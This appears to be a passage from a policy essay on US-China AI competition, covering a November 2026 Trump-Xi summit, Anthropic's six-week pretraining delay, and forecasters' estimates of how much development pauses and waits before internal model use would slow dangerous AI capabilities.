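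Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 18 and 19 November, at a summit of Asian and Pacific countries. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's statement afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. In the same week, the United States announced new limits on Chinese access to U.S. chips, which CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted among the strains on the truce.

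Both governments have accepted measures that don't slow them down and refused the ones that would, as the example predicts for two countries with a low v. These choices don't prove that hostility is the reason, because a government that thought the accident risk was small would do the same.

### One company slows down

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model to improve its security and alignment (making the model reliably do what its makers intend). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement. The delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and was not prompted by an incident. Amodei calls it very substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese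 models. Six weeks is between 12 and 23 per cent of a 6 to 12 month lead.

The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimates a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reports that the group's forecasting model shows the delay postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic's next AI model will arrive at least six weeks late, but dangerous capabilities are delayed less because the company's research continues and much of what its staff learn in the meantime can go into the later training run.

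| Measure | Median delay to full automation of AI research | Median delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| A 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| A 60 to 90-day wait | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait as an experiment, and Amodei wants a law to impose the longer one on all companies. The estimates assume that the waits apply throughout the period when AI is speeding up AI research, and that the longer one applies to every incremental improvement from January 2027. Lifland stresses that the estimates are highly uncertain. Still, they suggest that limits on a company's internal use of a finished model, which ordinary deployment controls don't cover, slow the dangerous part of the race far more than a pause before one training run.

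If the estimate of 2 to 3 days is roughly right, Anthropic gave up almost nothing in the race with China, and most of the delay's value comes from the security work it allows and the example it sets. Amodei relies on example, describing a "Race to the Top" in which companies copy good practices because recruits, and sometimes customers, prefer careful companies. This may work between American companies that hire from the same pool, but it seems unlikely to influence Chinese laboratories, which mostly recruit elsewhere and answer to a different government.

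Lifland and Amodei disagree most about China. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead would last, and so would probably require an agreement with Beijing. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and resume as slowly as possible if negotiations failed.

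His plan depends on Beijing seeing a pause as an offer. In September, Beijing treated a proposal to slow down as an attack, but that proposal came from a private company and was paired with export controls. Nobody has yet tested how China would respond to a pause that the American government imposed on its own companies and that Chinese officials could verify.
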